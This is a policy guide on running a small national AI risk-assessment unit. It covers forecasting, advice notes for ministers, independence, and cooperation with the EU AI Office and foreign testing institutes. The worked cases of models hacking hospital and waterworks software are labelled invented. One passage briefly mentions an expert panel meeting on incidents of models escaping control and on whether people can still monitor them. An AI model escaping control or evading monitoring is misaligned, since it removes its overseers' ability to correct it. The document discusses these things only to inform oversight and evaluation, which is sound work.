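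| Effect of AI | Yearly risk per weak hospital | Chance that at least one closes its emergency department | Yearly saving from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 22% | €3 million |
| Risk doubles | 2% | 40% | €6 million |
| Risk quadruples | 4% | 64% | €12 million |

The last column assumes that a closure costs €20 million and that the health ministry can protect 15 of the 25 hospitals almost completely. If the programme costs €4 million a year, it pays for itself once AI raises the risk by a third. Harm to patients, which the table leaves out, strengthens the case for the programme.

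The unit could test the best released models by letting them attack an isolated copy of the hospitals' software, but the result would not change the decision. If the models succeeded, the ministry would go ahead with the programme, as it would have done anyway. If they failed, the unit might lower its best guess only from a doubling to a 50% increase, because a failed test only sets a minimum for what models can do. The programme would still be worth its price, so the unit should send its answer without running the test.

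The percentages in the table assume that attacks on different hospitals are independent, which is doubtful because many hospitals buy the same patient-record system. If that system has a flaw, the chance that at least one hospital closes is lower than 40 percent, but one attack could close ten on the same day, leaving no hospital nearby to take the ambulances. The unit should find out which hospitals share a supplier and report the risk of simultaneous closures to the minister separately, because an average doesn't show it.

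Timing may change the advice more than any of these figures. If the programme cannot start protecting hospitals before summer, it will miss the months in which private attackers may first have such models, so the ministry will also need quicker measures. Haigh's advice includes disconnecting systems that do not need the internet, removing old equipment that nobody can update, and testing backups. A hospital can't switch off an old scanner that patients need, but it can put the scanner on a separate network.

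The unit would assess a question about call-centre jobs in the same way, but would weigh the factors differently. Exposure would be the share of calls that AI agents can handle from start to finish, and the defences would be notice periods and retraining. Adoption would probably matter most, because an employer has to change contracts, software and complaint procedures before it can do without staff. The unit's economist would therefore learn more from a monthly count of vacancies at the ten largest employers than from another benchmark.

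### Keeping score of forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September. Official forecasters also underestimated progress, and the UK institute had to revise its cyber trend twice.

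Many of these misses have the same cause, an acceleration that few people foresaw, so they give a unit less reason to raise every forecast than the same number of independent misses would. Raising a forecast after a surprise can also go wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

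With a month of the year left, METR's figure of up to 27 hours suggests that the January forecast was excellent and the revision much too high, but the comparison is imperfect because METR used new, harder tasks. Cotra's revised guess was about the kind of task in the old collection, and she doubted that anyone would be able to measure it. A unit can avoid such disputes by recording with each forecast the exact test and version, the date, and who will decide the outcome if the test changes.

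The unit can grade its forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the unit gives an event a 70 percent probability and it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it does not happen, the score is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Every year, the unit should compare its average score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that the past year's trend will continue, and use the rule if it scores better.

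A small unit will make too few forecasts in a year to judge its accuracy well. If it gives 20 events a 70 percent chance each, about 14 should happen, but anything from 12 to 16 would be normal. The unit can learn sooner whether its forecasts tend to be too high or too low. If it gives a median for 12 quantities, such as next year's best score on a certain benchmark, about six results should be higher. If the medians were accurate, nine or more results would be higher only about 7 percent of the time, so such a result would suggest that the unit's forecasts are probably too low. Forecasts that depend on the same trend should count as one, because otherwise a single surprise could look like a consistent error.

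Somebody outside the team, perhaps a statistician at the national statistics office, should score the forecasts. The forecaster should keep the original wording of every forecast and record each revision with its date and reason. Otherwise, if models improve faster over a year than anyone in the office expected, most of the staff will wrongly remember having predicted it.

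## Turning assessments into advice that government uses

On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two British ministers urged business leaders to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting. In *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they gave the AI Security Institute's test of the model as a reason. Six days later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), linked to the same test and told operators to assess the risk in line with their security duties.

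A test result led a regulator to write to companies within two weeks. The regulator could act this quickly because the institute had published the result while ministers were still deciding how to respond. A small unit can be nearly as quick using other people's tests if it has agreed beforehand what it will write, how soon and for whom.

### Four products

| Product | Timing | Length | Question it answers |
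|---|---|---|---|
| Same-week note | Within three working days of a major release | One page | Does anyone have to act now? |
| Situational assessment | Every three months | About ten pages, with a one-page summary | What has changed, and which plans should change with it? |
| Public report | Once a year | About 30 pages | What should parliament, companies and citizens know? |
| Answer on request | Within five working days | One or two pages | Whatever the ministry asked |

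The example above allows 200 working days a year for twenty urgent questions. Eight same-week notes at ten days each, plus 20 days to turn the four assessments into a public report, would take half of that time and leave enough for only ten questions. The unit therefore cannot write a note on every model release. It should write one if the model could change a decision that a ministry has made or must soon make.

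Alarming press coverage is another good reason to send ministries a short note, even when the model is unremarkable. Three sentences explaining why nobody needs to act can save six ministries from asking separately.

### A same-week note

The following note is invented, including the model and all the figures. It is set in the same imaginary country as the hospital example above.

> **INVENTED EXAMPLE. Restricted to the cabinet and named officials.**
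>
> **Subject:** Corvid 3, an open-weight model released on Tuesday 9 February 2027. Note of Friday 12 February.
>
> **Decision:** Should 25 weakly defended hospitals install the January security update now instead of in April? The health minister needs to decide by Wednesday 17 February.
>
> **Findings:** Anyone can download Corvid 3 and run it privately. In our test it took over an isolated copy of the hospitals' patient-record system in four of ten attempts. The best earlier open-weight model failed in all ten. The copy had no staff defending it and lacked the January update.
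>
> **Judgement:** We see a 30 percent chance that an AI-assisted attack closes at least one emergency department by the end of June. Before this release we put it at 15 percent.
>
> **Options:** (A) Update now, for €400,000 in overtime and one night of reduced service per hospital. (B) Wait until April, at no extra cost. (C) Cut off remote access until April, which takes two days to set up and stops doctors reading scans from home.
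>
> **Recommendation:** We recommend A, and C for any hospital that cannot update by the end of February.
>
> **Not known:** We don't know whether the model can get past staff who watch the network at night.
>
> **What would change our view:** Our view would change if the model failed to take over a copy with the January update. We will test this next week and send the next note on 19 February.

The decision comes near the top because a minister may read no further. The note gives the earlier estimate of 15 percent so that the reader can see that 30 percent is an increase. Staff can prepare much of such a note before any release, including the list of hospitals, the cost of each option and the name of the official who must act.

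### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR recently found, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. A minister who relies on a six-month-old assessment is therefore using a figure about a third of the current value. The table gives the same calculation for assessments of other ages and for the slower, seven-month trend.

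| Age of the assessment | Understated by, doubling every 3.6 months | Understated by, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.05 times | 1.02 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 10 times | 3.3 times |

Danger also depends on the country's defences, so a horizon three times as long does not mean three times the danger. But the calculation is a good reason to keep editing times short. If the unit stops collecting evidence six weeks before it delivers a quarterly assessment, the evidence will be four and a half months old when the next edition arrives, and the actual horizon will be 2.4 times the published figure. With two weeks of editing, it will be about twice the published figure. The unit can reduce the error further by printing, next to each current figure, the value it expects when the next edition is due.

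### The Dutch study that took three and a half years

The documents mostly support CFG's criticism of *Mission AI*, the study by the Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR). The government requested the advice on 11 June 2018, according to Blok's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2021). The Council's letter to the prime minister in the Dutch original, WRR's *Opgave AI* (2021), is dated 5 November 2021, three years and five months later, which is close to CFG's figure. But CFG also writes that the study appeared three weeks before ChatGPT, when it appeared a year and about three weeks before.

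CFG's complaint that the study fails to mention large language models is not quite accurate either. The opening chapter, WRR's *AI at a Turning Point*, begins with a quotation from a newspaper essay by GPT-3, a large language model, and lists the essay among news stories. But Prins and colleagues did not treat the essay as a sign of what was coming. Their section on the future of AI research covers hybrid systems, brain-like chips and the possibility of another "AI winter", but not language models. One of their examples of a question that algorithms struggled with was whether Prince William or his young son was taller.

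A faster study might also have failed to foresee ChatGPT, given how often forecasters have underestimated AI. But a body that reports every three months could have corrected its assessment early in 2023. The preface to the English edition of *Mission AI*, published that year, says the editors adapted the text for foreign readers but did not update it.

The government was also slow to reply. Blok, the economics minister, left the reply to the next cabinet, partly because the study was long and made many recommendations. The reply, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), came on 7 October 2022. Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) records that a parliamentary committee debated it on 25 January 2023. This was more than four and a half years after the request and eight weeks after ChatGPT's release.

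The Council can hardly be blamed for working as designed. Its task is long-term advice, it interviewed more than 170 experts, and outside reviewers read its work before publication. Some of its advice is still sound, such as the proposal for an AI coordination centre firmly linked to political decision-making. A government can at least set a deadline for its own replies, such as the 30 days in the model mandate.

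### Who receives the advice

| Recipient | What it can decide | What it should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government's office | Which ministry leads, and what to do in a crisis | Everything, with a right for the unit's head to brief in person |
| National security council | The response to threats that cross ministries | Classified assessments, as a fixed agenda item every quarter |
| Digital ministry | Which AI products the state buys, and its position in Brussels | All notes and assessments |
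| Interior ministry | Police, civil protection and often the cybersecurity agency | All notes and assessments, with names of exposed organisations |
| Defence ministry | Protection of military networks and supplies | Classified assessments and notes on cyber and weapons risks |
| Labour ministry | Retraining and unemployment support | Unclassified assessments, with a section on jobs |
| Parliament | Laws and budgets | Public versions, hearings with the unit's head, and closed briefings for a committee that may see secrets |

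The mandate should name these recipients, because a unit that depends on a minister to forward its work can lose its readers whenever the minister dislikes a conclusion. The labour ministry is the easiest to forget, since it is seldom on distribution lists for security papers. Parliament should get the public version by the time the minister replies in writing. If it has to wait for a full cabinet position, it may debate old advice, as the Dutch committee did.

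The right to receive advice is different from the right to commission it. Seven recipients who can each demand an answer within five days would soon use up the year's allowance of urgent questions. The unit's head should therefore keep a single list of requests, and the head of government's office should settle disputes about which requests come first.

Several of these readers lack a security clearance, so it is best to write the unclassified text first and put secrets in an annex, including the names of exposed hospitals and anything else the mandate exempts from publication. The main text and the annex should give the same probabilities and conclusions, because a leak would discredit both if the public had been told that a risk was low and the cabinet that it was high.

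Publishing an assessment also makes it easier for other bodies to use. Ofcom could link to the British test in its letter to companies only because the institute had put it on a public website.

### Finding, judgement and recommendation

A finding is something testers observed and others could check, such as four successes in ten attempts. A judgement is the unit's interpretation, such as a 30 percent chance of a closure by June. A recommendation also depends on what an action costs and how much risk the government will accept. The AI Security Institute separated these in its report on Mythos Preview, which gives the results first, then a section on implications and then one on what organisations should do.

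The institute's distinctions became less clear as others described the test. The institute had called the model "a step up" over earlier ones. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that it was "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed, while Black called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. The ministers also wrote that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. In February the institute had estimated 4.7 months, and only for cyber skills. The difference may be due to rounding or a newer estimate, but a four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year rather than nearly sixfold.

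Neither letter mentioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, although the institute had stressed such limits, as The Record pointed out. The omission probably did little harm, because the ministers asked only for basic precautions that were sensible anyway, but it would have mattered if they had told hospitals to disconnect their systems.

A unit can prevent some of this by ending each note with two sentences that others may copy, one stating the main finding and one stating its most important limitation. The unit should also ask to check any public statement that cites its work. Checking takes an hour, and the ministry still decides what to announce.

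### Should the unit recommend policy?

Officials and experts disagree about whether a technical body should tell ministers what to do or only set out their options. Those who favour recommendations argue that a minister with five days to decide wants an answer, and that the people who ran the test often know best which measures would work. Listing options can also be a way for the body to avoid responsibility, since it never commits to advice that could prove wrong.

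One reason for a unit to describe options without recommending any is that most policy choices involve more than technical knowledge. An expert on malware has no special insight into whether €4 million should go to hospital networks or to ambulances. Wählisch argues that decisions about acceptable risk are political, while scientific findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. This separation is harder to keep if the unit campaigns for a policy, because opponents will start to doubt the unit's measurements, perhaps with reason.

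The disagreement is mostly about trust. If ministers can reject a recommendation and still trust the evidence behind it, making recommendations does little harm. It is riskier for the unit in a country where a rejected proposal becomes a public quarrel.

To decide whether to recommend an action or only describe the options, the unit can ask whether two experts who agreed on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about what to do. They are unlikely to disagree about installing an available security update, so the unit should recommend it. They might well disagree about banning a model from public offices or spending more on training call-centre workers, so the unit should describe the options, with the cost and likely effect of each, and leave the choice to the minister. It should also make few recommendations, since the number in the Dutch study was one of Blok's reasons for postponing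 a reply to it.

### Independence and the American example

The history of the American institute, now called CAISI, helps in judging which protections matter most. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new name in June 2025 in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to CIO Dive. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre would now study "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as foreign influence through rivals' AI systems.

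Some saw continuity in this change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as the institute's core mission under a new name. The centre stayed inside the national standards institute, NIST, and according to NIST (2025) became industry's main contact for testing. An elected government is also entitled to change a public body's priorities. A European unit with a security mandate would study much the same risks.

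The events of 2026 did more damage to the centre's usefulness as an adviser. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter praised the centre for comparing Chinese and American models in public and cited a press report that the White House had reined it in (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August, a Democratic congressman was still complaining that the centre withheld findings on Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Criticism from both parties had evidently not changed the policy by then.

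The centre also kept losing its leaders. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and then replaced him while he was still starting the job. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

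A European government can guard against both problems. It can make publication automatic after 30 days unless the unit's head applies one of the mandate's exceptions, so that a minister cannot block a report by failing to respond. It can appoint the head for five years, which is longer than most parliamentary terms, and allow dismissal only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, with written reasons to parliament. A poor appointee could then stay for five years, so a probationary year is sensible. The government should also settle its rules on former employers before it picks a candidate, because a dispute over them could end the appointment in the first week despite the fixed term.

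These rules are safest in law, though any government can still cut the unit's budget. If people in several ministries and in parliament regularly read the unit's work, they will at least notice a cut and object to it.

### Measuring whether anyone uses the advice

| Measure | How to collect it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that cite the unit | Search cabinet papers and budget requests | Ministries may cite advice for a decision they had already made |
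| Response time | Count working days from question to answer | A quick answer can be a shallow one |
| Forecasts that proved right | Have an outsider score them every year | A small unit makes few forecasts |
| Ministries that return | Count those that ask again within a year | They may return because the unit agrees with them |
| Changes outside government | Ask hospitals, developers and foreign institutes what they changed or which tools they adopted | They might have done it anyway |

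The British test of Mythos Preview does well on the first measure. The two letters cited it, and so did the security minister in a speech later in April (UK Government, 2026). But the ministers asked only for ordinary precautions, so the test probably had more effect on when they wrote and how much attention their letter got than on what they asked for. The unit should therefore ask decision-makers, soon after each decision, what they would have done without its advice.

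Some of the best results will be secret, such as a weakness that a power company fixed in time. Wählisch suggests reporting these as combined figures and anonymous case studies. The yearly public report is a good place for them, along with the forecasts that turned out wrong.

The clearest sign of failure is a report that nobody requested or responded to. One such report may be an accident, but after two in a row the head of the unit should visit the intended readers and ask what they have to decide in the next three months. If ministries read the advice but it arrives after their decisions, the unit needs better contacts with the people who plan cabinet meetings. If ministries pay consultants to answer questions the unit could have answered, they may find its papers too technical or want a more convenient answer.

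It is harder to notice when the minister's wishes influence the unit's conclusions, because nobody involved objects. To check for this, the unit can ask each ministry to write down the answer it expects when it submits a question. If honest analysis would contradict the expected answer one time in five, the chance of 20 answers without a contradiction is about 1 percent (0.8²⁰). A unit that has given the expected answer 20 times in a row should send its next few drafts to an outside expert who does not know what the ministry expects.

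## Working with the EU AI Office and other states' bodies

A national unit can warn its ministers within days but cannot make a developer change a model, because only the EU AI Office can enforce the AI Act for general-purpose models. Most formal ways of asking the Office for help are open only to the national market surveillance authority, so a unit without regulatory powers should agree with that authority in advance how they will handle an urgent case.

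### Who can use which channel

The AI Board is the most political channel. Each Member State sends one representative, who may come from any public body. A government could appoint the head of the unit, but the representative also has to help coordinate the authorities that enforce the Act, which is a poor fit for someone leading a non-regulatory unit. The unit would do better to brief the representative and attend when the Board invites outside experts. Briefing is worthwhile because the AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 92*.

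Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the scientific panel of 60 experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the Act's systemic-risk category. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* lets any member start preparing an alert but requires a majority of the panel to support it, which means 31 votes if all seats are filled. The Commission can then choose whether to use its powers.

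A unit cannot issue an alert or demand one, but it can send evidence to panel members. The European Commission's list of experts includes at least one national of every Member State. These experts serve in a personal capacity and must keep the panel's work confidential, so they can receive a unit's evidence but cannot report back on what the panel did with it. The panel can also hold a hearing if at least three members ask for one. The hearing's conclusions are public, so it suits a general problem better than an unpatched flaw.

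National authorities can ask the panel for help too, but only with enforcing the Act. An authority could ask for a virologist to help investigate a product, but a unit could not ask for one to check a briefing for the health minister. Since July 2026, under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, states that use the experts may have to pay them at the Commission's rate.

The same law created a formal way for market surveillance authorities to ask the AI Office to act on AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the model. An authority must have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement and must send its request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office then has up to four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. If an authority's market surveillance work requires action on the model itself, it can ask the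 Commission to use its powers, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer.

| Channel | Who can use it | What a non-regulatory unit can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Board | One representative per Member State | Brief the representative, and attend if invited |
| Panel alert | A majority of the panel | Send evidence to members |
| Panel's help with enforcement | Market surveillance authorities and Member States | Suggest a request to the authority |
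| Request about an AI system | Market surveillance authority, through the single point of contact | Write the technical part |
| Request about a model | Market surveillance authority | Write the technical part |
| Informal letter or call to the AI Office | Anyone | Use it freely, with no right to an answer |

The German institute can pass cases to the AI Office more directly than most units, because one of its two founding agencies, the Bundesnetzagentur, is also a market surveillance authority. The drawback is the distrust from developers that Pralle and colleagues fear. A unit hosted separately from the authority needs an extra day to pass on a case, which matters little because the AI Office has four months to reply.

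### Confidentiality and national security

A unit should not expect the AI Office to share what it obtains through its legal powers. Everyone who helps to apply the AI Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The European Union's amendments are stricter for investigations of AI systems. Officials may use the information they collect only for the purposes of the Act, which presumably do not include briefing a defence ministry. Even the authority that requested an investigation receives only updates without confidential information.

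Information that the unit sends to the AI Office is fairly well protected. A company under investigation can ask to see the AI Office's file, but not its correspondence with national authorities. However, the AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, so the unit should write each paper assuming that the developer may one day read it, and leave out anything that would reveal a secret source.

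Different limits apply to sharing information with the UK or the US. The Act lets the Commission and Member States exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The British institute is not a regulator, so a unit should not forward it documents from an AI Act investigation. The unit can share results from its own tests with the institute, unless an agreement with the developer forbids this.

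The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties let a state withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. An intelligence service's concern about a commercial model does not by itself exempt the model from the AI Office's oversight. In practice, the unit can tell the AI Office what the model can do and withhold the list of places where it could do damage.

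### One case from the first test to the AI Office

In this invented example, the unit tests a widely used model on a Monday through an ordinary paid account. In six of ten attempts, the model takes control of an isolated copy of the software that runs most of the country's waterworks, even with its safeguards on. Waterworks in five other Member States use the same software.

A second tester repeats the attack from another account, and both save the complete logs. That evening, the head of the unit calls the cybersecurity agency and the office of the head of government, because they can reduce the danger at once. The agency tells the waterworks to disconnect remote access.

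On Tuesday morning, the unit informs the company that makes the software, which can fix the flaw, and the model's developer, which may be able to block the technique within days. Telling the developer now gives it time to prepare its defence, but waiting would leave the waterworks in other countries exposed for longer, and the unit already has the logs.

The unit also informs the market surveillance authority on Tuesday. It may name the developer because this case falls under the model mandate's exception for serious, imminent harm. The authority sends the AI Office a request, and the unit's head phones the office so that someone there knows the request is urgent.

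On Wednesday, the cybersecurity agency warns the other five states through the EU's network of national incident response teams. The unit also asks a partner institute to repeat the test, because ministers in six countries may soon have to rely on the result.

| Recipient | What the unit shares | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Own cybersecurity agency and head of government's office | Everything | Nothing |
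| Software maker | The flaw and how to reproduce it | Which waterworks are exposed |
| Model developer | Prompts, logs and model version | Which waterworks are exposed, and the software maker's trade secrets |
| Market surveillance authority and AI Office | Model version, results, logs and the number of countries affected | Which waterworks are exposed |
| Other states' agencies | The warning and the temporary protection | The working attack |
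| Partner institute | The test and its settings | Which waterworks are exposed |

If the unit had found the problem while testing an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer, it would first have to check that the agreement's exception for such harm covered the case.

The AI Office must then decide which powers to use. A dangerous capability is not in itself an infringement, so the new route for AI systems works only if the authority can name a rule that the developer has probably broken. The office has a better option for the model, because the European Commission's text allows it to evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if nobody suspects an infringement. The risk must exist at Union level, so the request should prominently mention the six countries.

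The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. After consulting the Board, it can evaluate the model itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through an API (a connection that lets software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. Its request must state the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. If the evaluation gives rise to serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

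The AI Office's powers over a chatbot built on the model are more like those of a competition authority. Under the EU's amendments, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order the company to explain its system. A company that refuses to cooperate risks penalty payments of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

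None of this protects the waterworks in the first week. The AI Office may take four months from Tuesday's request to announce whether it will open a case. The request is still worth sending, because disconnecting remote access protects one kind of software, and better safeguards could also protect kinds that nobody has tested. The unit should ask the authority for an update after a month, and tell ministers if the developer has fixed the problem in the meantime.

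The AI Office may want the unit's help with its investigation. For cases about AI systems, it can appoint experts from national competent authorities, with those authorities' agreement, or independent outside experts. The unit's staff do not belong to a competent authority, and it is unclear whether government employees would count as independent. Even if they did, the head of the unit should limit their role to explaining their own test. If the unit helped build a case against one developer, developers would rightly see it as part of the enforcement system.

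### The AI Office's experts and its own testing

The panel also acts without being asked. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which models had escaped control, according to the European Commission. The experts also discussed whether people can still monitor models effectively, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A unit should ask its government's Board representative about such meetings, since they cover questions similar to its own.

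The Expert Forum on Frontier AI brings together more than 100 people from European AI developers, investors, universities and think tanks, with representatives of the Commission and Member States. It first met in April 2026, and the AI Office published a summary of the experts' views in July (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026). The experts called computing infrastructure and the energy to run it the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also warned that weaker models are an imperfect substitute for frontier ones, and that the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe's position.

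This is mainly advice on industrial policy, from a group that includes companies and investors with an interest in public support. It took three months to appear and is not the Commission's official position. The AI Office plans more workshops and written exchanges while it works on the recommendations. A twelve-person unit could reasonably send someone to a workshop on access to models, where it has experience to offer, and leave the rest to the economics ministry.

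It is harder to find out how much testing the AI Office can do itself. The safety unit's 40 or so staff also have to supervise developers, and there seems to be no public figure for how many models they can evaluate in a year. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, covering risks ranging from chemical and biological weapons to loss of control. This suggests contractors will do a good part of the work.

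The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget procedure. So a national unit should ask the office which evaluations it plans for the next six months before assuming that the office will run a particular test. If the office cannot share its plans, it could at least tell the unit which subjects it doesn't expect to cover.

### The International Network and its joint tests

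The network that grew out of the Seoul summit had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU. According to CSIS, Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but were not founding members. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "AI Safety Institutes" from the name. The new name describes their joint work fairly well, since most of it concerns how to measure models.

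The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, for academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that the results could change with small differences in method and with the techniques computing providers use to make a model run faster. Two institutes can therefore get different scores for nominally the same model, even if neither has made a mistake.

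In a second exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of scoring by another AI model both varied by language and type of harm, so people still had to check the scores. English and French were the only official EU languages in the test. A unit in Prague or Lisbon could therefore contribute something the larger institutes lack by translating the prompts into Czech or Portuguese and having native speakers check the scores.

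The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on testing methods rather than on ranking the models. This was sensible, because agents take many steps, and small differences in their tools or limits can add up to different results. But ministers cannot expect the network to announce which models are dangerous. A small unit benefits from membership mainly by learning how to run tests that others will trust.

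France has its own seat alongside the EU's, so a Member State can be represented separately. France, Kenya and Australia all joined before they had institutes, so a Member State without one could propose a team from existing bodies, although there seems to be no published procedure for admitting new members. Until it gets a seat, the state can offer the AI Office testers or translations for the next joint exercise.

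A state with its own seat should agree with the AI Office on who speaks about what. The Office can present the AI Act and its own evaluations, while the national unit presents its own tests and anything that concerns national security. Otherwise, two European delegations may promise to run the same test or contradict each other about the law.

### Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

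Germany began building contacts before its institute had a permanent form. Pralle and colleagues report that by early August 2026 it was already in contact with its French and British counterparts and with the AI Office. Joint statements with both countries indicate that the German institute should join the international network. France and the United Kingdom had started earlier and, according to CSIS, had a partnership on AI safety by autumn 2024.

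It is hard to tell from these statements what the bodies share. Useful evidence of cooperation would be a test that two of them ran together, or a warning that one received from another before it was public. Until such evidence appears, a fourth country should treat the German, French and British contacts as an opportunity to join rather than as a working system it can rely on.

The Dutch cabinet wants to join the network while it is still deciding whether to have an institute. The French example suggests this order is possible. In *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, the cabinet also promises to concentrate its AI diplomacy on a few coalitions and to examine international initiatives critically for added value and overlap. It could apply that test here by asking what a seat would give the Netherlands that published reports cannot. A seat would probably bring early contact with other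 testers and a say in what they test next, but only if a Dutch expert has time to take part.

Prime Minister Jetten prefers an institute set up with France, the United Kingdom and Germany, which would be a much bigger commitment than joining a network. The partners would have to settle who pays, who employs the staff and whose secrecy rules apply, and the United Kingdom is outside the EU. Testing one model together would be a good trial of the partnership. If the four governments cannot agree within a few months on what to test and who may see the results, a joint institute would be premature.

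### Ways to divide the work

Specialising by risk area saves the most time. The illustrative twelve-person unit can run four rounds of tests a year, enough to test four models in one area. If three such units each take a different area, such as cyber, biology and loss of control, together they can test four models in all three. Each unit still needs someone who can read the others' results and notice when they do not apply to its own country. The units also come to depend on one another, so they should agree to give a year's notice before giving up an area.

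Sharing test suites requires less trust. Units can exchange tests in a common format, such as the one used by Inspect, the British institute's free platform, and run them on the models they can access. Once a test is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or not, which would inflate later scores. Partners should therefore keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly.

Exchanging staff helps with problems that documents don't solve. A tester who spends three months at another institute learns which failures its staff attribute to the model and which to the test. Each unit gives up about 50 working days of its own employee's time but receives a visitor in return. A unit of twelve people can manage about one exchange a year. The visitor may need a security clearance before doing any useful work, but two states that trust each other's vetting can avoid this delay by recognising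 each other's clearances.

Mutual acceptance means that a unit uses a partner's result without repeating the test. It should do this only if the partner documents its tests as fully as the unit documents its own, including the number of attempts and the limits on each, and has read the successful runs. The unit still judges for itself what the result means for its own country. It could also repeat the tests behind one result in ten, chosen at random, which would catch sloppy work with little extra work.

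The most ambitious option is for several small states to share one unit. On the budget figures above, three states could share a twelve-person unit for about €1.1 million each. If each state also kept three staff at home, for about €0.7 million, it would pay about €1.8 million in total, instead of €3.2 million for a full unit of its own.

The treaty or contract for such a unit should settle whose questions come first when a new model appears. The members could reserve 15 percent of the working time, or about 300 days a year, for each member's own questions and decide jointly on the rest. Because they have three market surveillance authorities between them, they should name the one that will normally contact the AI Office. The head needs a single employer, because three governments can hardly all be responsible for the same person's salary and clearance.

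| Arrangement | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation by risk area | Three or four units of similar size | Nobody covers an area if one partner stops |
| Shared test suites | Any unit with its own testers | Tests leak into training data |
| Exchanged staff | Units that already work together | A small team loses somebody for months |
| Mutual acceptance of results | Units that publish their methods | One mistake spreads to several governments |
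| One unit for several states | Small neighbours with similar needs | Disputes over whose question comes first |

Most units should start with shared tests and mutual acceptance, because both are easy to stop if they don't work well. Specialisation makes sense after a year or two, once the partners know each other's work.

### When two findings conflict

Suppose one unit reports that a model completed an attack in four of ten attempts, and a partner reports one in ten. Two identical tests of the same model would produce a gap at least this large about 30 percent of the time, though a newspaper could easily present it as a dispute. If each unit had made 50 attempts and found the same rates, with 20 successes against 5, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The units should therefore first check whether chance could explain the difference between their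 results.

If two units' results differ by more than chance would explain, they should compare settings and exchange logs. The joint tests suggest the cause will often be a small difference in method, such as a shorter time limit. Each unit can then run the other's version of the test. If the logs confirm the successes behind the higher result, that result deserves more weight as evidence of what the model can do.

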